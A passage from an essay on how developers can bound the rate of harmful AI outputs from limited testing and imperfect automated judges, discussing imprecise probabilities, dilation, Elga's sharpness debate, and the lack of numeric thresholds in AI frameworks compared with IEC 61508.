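| Nothing | 2.19% |
| 45,000 more tests of the same kinds, with flags at the same rate | 2.10% |
| Unlimited tests of the same kinds, with flags at the same rate | 2.07% |
| 500 random tests of the untested part, with no flags | 0.20% |
| No service for the untested part | 0.19% |

The fourth row assumes that the judge also catches at least 80% of harmful outputs for the new kinds of request. With only 500 outputs, people could read them all instead.

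This decision requires far fewer than 500 tests. The upper bound falls below 1% if the developer can show that at most about 40% of the untested requests lead to harm. Testing eight of those requests at random and finding no harm is enough to show this. The developer could also defend the 40% limit by argument.

The 0.20% combines two 95% limits, one for each part of the traffic. Each has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so we can guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold. Setting each limit at 97.5% restores 95% confidence in the total, but it raises the bound to 0.23% and the number of clean tests needed from eight to ten. If the sensitivity floor also comes from a sample, three limits must share the 5% chance of error, and the bound rises to 0.25%. To justify the 80% floor at that stricter level, the judge must catch 19 out of 19 harmful outputs, instead of 14 out of 14.

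Refusing only the untested requests is a third option, and it changes the comparison. Suppose every response brings the same benefit, and measure value in units of the cost of one harmful response. For every 100 requests, treating the 95% limit as known:

| Option | Lowest net value | Highest net value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve everything | −1.19 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| Serve only the tested kinds | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
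| Serve nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Serving only the tested kinds of request is better than serving nothing at every possible harm rate, so even the permissive rules now exclude serving nothing. They still allow the developer to serve everything, because the untested requests might be harmless. The worst-loss and regret rules both favour serving only the tested kinds. Applied to the untested requests alone, the formula for a random share gives 1%. Serving that share hardly changes the worst regret, but it would give reviewers a random sample to read.

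The developer can refuse these requests only if it can recognise them. If it misses a tenth of them, the upper bound on the harm rate among served requests is about 0.40% instead of 0.19%.

### What has to fit below the threshold

The worked case is an instance of a general condition. Let $u$ be the untested share of use and $\bar r_u$ the highest harm rate possible there, which is 1 if nobody knows anything about it. Let $\hat w$ be the share of tests flagged, $e$ the allowance for sampling error and $a$ the floor on the judge's sensitivity. The evidence supports release if

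$$u\,\bar r_u+(1-u)\,\frac{\hat w+e}{a}\;<\;r^*$$

The allowances for all sources of uncertainty must total less than $r^*$. If nothing limits the harm in the untested part, that part's share of traffic must be below $r^*$, and more testing elsewhere cannot make up for a larger share. $u$ should also include traffic from people who try to fool the judge, unless reviewers read a random sample of it.

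Even with complete coverage and no flags, the developer needs about $3/(a\,r^*)$ tests. The judge's false alarms also count towards $\hat w$. If the judge flags 0.1% of harmless outputs and has a sensitivity floor of 80%, no number of tests can bring the upper bound much below 0.125% unless people check the flagged outputs.

Suppose the developer gives half the budget to untested traffic and half to a clean run, with the same 80% floor. The requirements are then:

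| Break-even rate | Largest untested share | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 750 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 7,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 75,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0005% | 750,000 |

Automated testing could supply the number of tests in the last row. The requirement in the second column is harder to meet, because a developer would have to show that the tests represent all but 1 in 200,000 real requests.

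Evidence for refusal is easier to obtain because harm found in the tested part raises the lower bound regardless of the harm rate in the untested part. In the worked case, about 65 confirmed harmful outputs in the 5,000 tests would put the lower bound above 1% with 95% confidence, even if the other 2% were never tested.

### Paralysis and dilation

Critics of interval-valued probabilities object that wide intervals leave people unable to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* attributes this objection to the philosopher Jon Williamson, and replies that such models are partly meant to represent options as incomparable. That is a fair defence of intervals as a description of evidence, but a developer still has to choose what to do. In the worked case, the bounds ruled out one of three options and showed which evidence was missing. Choosing between the other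 two requires a further rule, and a developer who picks the rule after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the answer they want. Kaur recommends registering the decision criteria in advance for a similar reason.

A stranger objection is that new evidence can widen an interval. Suppose a long record shows that exactly 1% of a chatbot's outputs are harmful. A new detector flags 1% of outputs, and nobody has checked its verdicts. The detector might flag all the harmful outputs or none of them, so the chance that a flagged output is harmful is anywhere from 0% to 100%. For an unflagged output, it is between 0% and 1.01%. Whichever verdict the evaluator sees, they go from a precise figure of 1% to an interval.

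Statisticians call this dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it in 1993. It can make information seem harmful. Suppose the harm from a harmful output is 50 times the benefit of an average one, so the break-even rate is 2%. Without the detector, the developer shows every output. In units of the harm from one harmful output, 100 outputs bring a benefit of 2 and a harm of 1, for a net value of 1. With the detector, a developer who applies the worst-loss rule after each verdict will withhold the one flagged output in 100. In the worst case, the detector is useless, all the harm remains, and the net value falls to 0.98, so the developer would have done better never to see the verdicts. For someone with a single probability distribution, free information can't lower the expected value of a decision, roughly speaking, by a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967.

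The philosopher Roger White built a puzzle on the same effect. Someone takes a claim you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They paint over the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, toss it, and show you that the claim landed face up. Before the toss, the probability of heads was one half. Now it equals the probability of the claim, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The interval would have been the same if the denial had landed face up. White argues that if you know you will end up with that interval either way, you should have it already.

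The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the two outcomes leave you in different states, although the intervals match. The distributions that make the claim likely also make heads likely if the claim is face up, but unlikely if its denial is face up, and the interval alone doesn't show this link.

Dilation is less troubling for harm rates than it looks. It occurs only when the new evidence might be related to harm in an unknown way. If the evaluator knew that the detector's flags were independent of harm, the estimated rate would stay at 1% for both flagged and unflagged outputs. Even with dilation, the average over all outputs remains 1%, because only the separate estimates for flagged and unflagged outputs widen. Ordinary measurement can narrow them again. If reviewers find that 30% of flagged outputs are harmful, the rate for unflagged ones becomes about 0.7%, and both intervals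 shrink to points, apart from sampling error.

### The case for a single probability

A single probability distribution would have decided the worked case. Given the observed flags and a sensitivity of 80%, anyone who expects less than about 46% of the untested requests to lead to harm would calculate an expected harm rate below 1% and release the model. Many people would readily accept that assumption, which makes refusal based on the bounds look overcautious.

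Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has a single probability for every claim. Imagine someone whose probability for rain is the interval from 10% to 80%. They learn that they will receive two offers, one straight after the other:

| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| A | −$10 | +$15 |
| B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

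Elga argues that rejecting both bets is irrational because accepting both guarantees $5. A person with a single probability will never reject both, since bet A is attractive whenever the probability of rain is below 60%, and bet B whenever it is above 40%. But someone with the interval may regard each bet as optional and turn down first one and then the other.

Elga rejects several proposed solutions. One is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%, but evidence too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45% is also too vague to justify betting at exactly those odds. Another is that a person who turns down A must accept B. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money faces the same payoffs from B whether or not they were offered A, so the earlier refusal can't change what is rational now.

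Elga (2012) later withdrew part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceding that it does not work against the worst-loss rule. A person who follows that rule can foresee that after accepting A they would also accept B, because the pair guarantees $5 while A alone might lose $10. They can also foresee that after rejecting A they would reject B and gain nothing, so they accept both. Elga still objects that the rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information, as it did with the detector.

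Chandler makes a related criticism in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga valued each bet as if the other didn't exist, although the person knows that both are coming. Chandler also shows that at least one rule for intervals satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and that Elga gives no reason to insist on the stronger one. Bradley and Steele likewise argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

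The replies refute the claim that every rule for intervals fails, but each rule still has some awkward consequence. The same difficulty arises with De Finetti and Savage's 200 tickets, and the practical lesson is the same. A developer should compare whole policies, such as "test, then release if there are no flags, then monitor", rather than judge each step on its own.

An evaluator can accommodate both views by publishing the bounds and stating what a decision-maker would have to believe about the missing number to release the model. Anyone who disagrees with the release can then see which figure to challenge. In the worked case, this is the 46% figure for someone who uses a single probability and the 40% limit for someone who minimises the worst loss.

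### Thresholds in rules and frameworks

All this requires a break-even rate, and the main rules for advanced AI don't provide one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in July 2025, sets no numerical limit on the rate of harmful outputs. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to define their own measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and to justify which risks they accept. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimates may be qualitative.

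The frameworks that the largest developers published in 2025 don't contain such a limit either. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all tie stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities described in words. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's framework quantifies severity, counting the death or grave injury of thousands of people as severe harm, but it sets no limit on the probability of such harm.

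Capability thresholds suit catastrophic misuse, but they concern what a model can do, while a harm rate measures how often it produces harmful outputs. A developer can comply with all of these documents without stating a harm rate at which it would refuse to release a model.

Published results often lack the detail needed to compare them with a threshold. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful cases and tests. None of the disclosures described how far the tests depended on one another. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes these figures, the evidence threshold, and the cost ratio and prior odds used to set it. Under the template, a developer that suspects a harm is too rare for any feasible test to rule out would say so explicitly and report the other evidence it relies on.

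Industrial safety engineering does use numbers. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure when the system is needed. The last column applies the exact 95% limit from a clean run to the upper end of each range:

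| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Clean tests to show it is below the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

An AI system's output filter is the closest counterpart, because it also matters only when something else has gone wrong. The filter in the earlier example, which missed 30% of the model's harmful outputs, would not reach even the lowest level. The comparison is limited, though, because engineers calculate these probabilities mainly for random hardware faults. Software faults come from design mistakes, so for software the standard relies largely on prescribed development and testing practices, which are stricter at higher levels.
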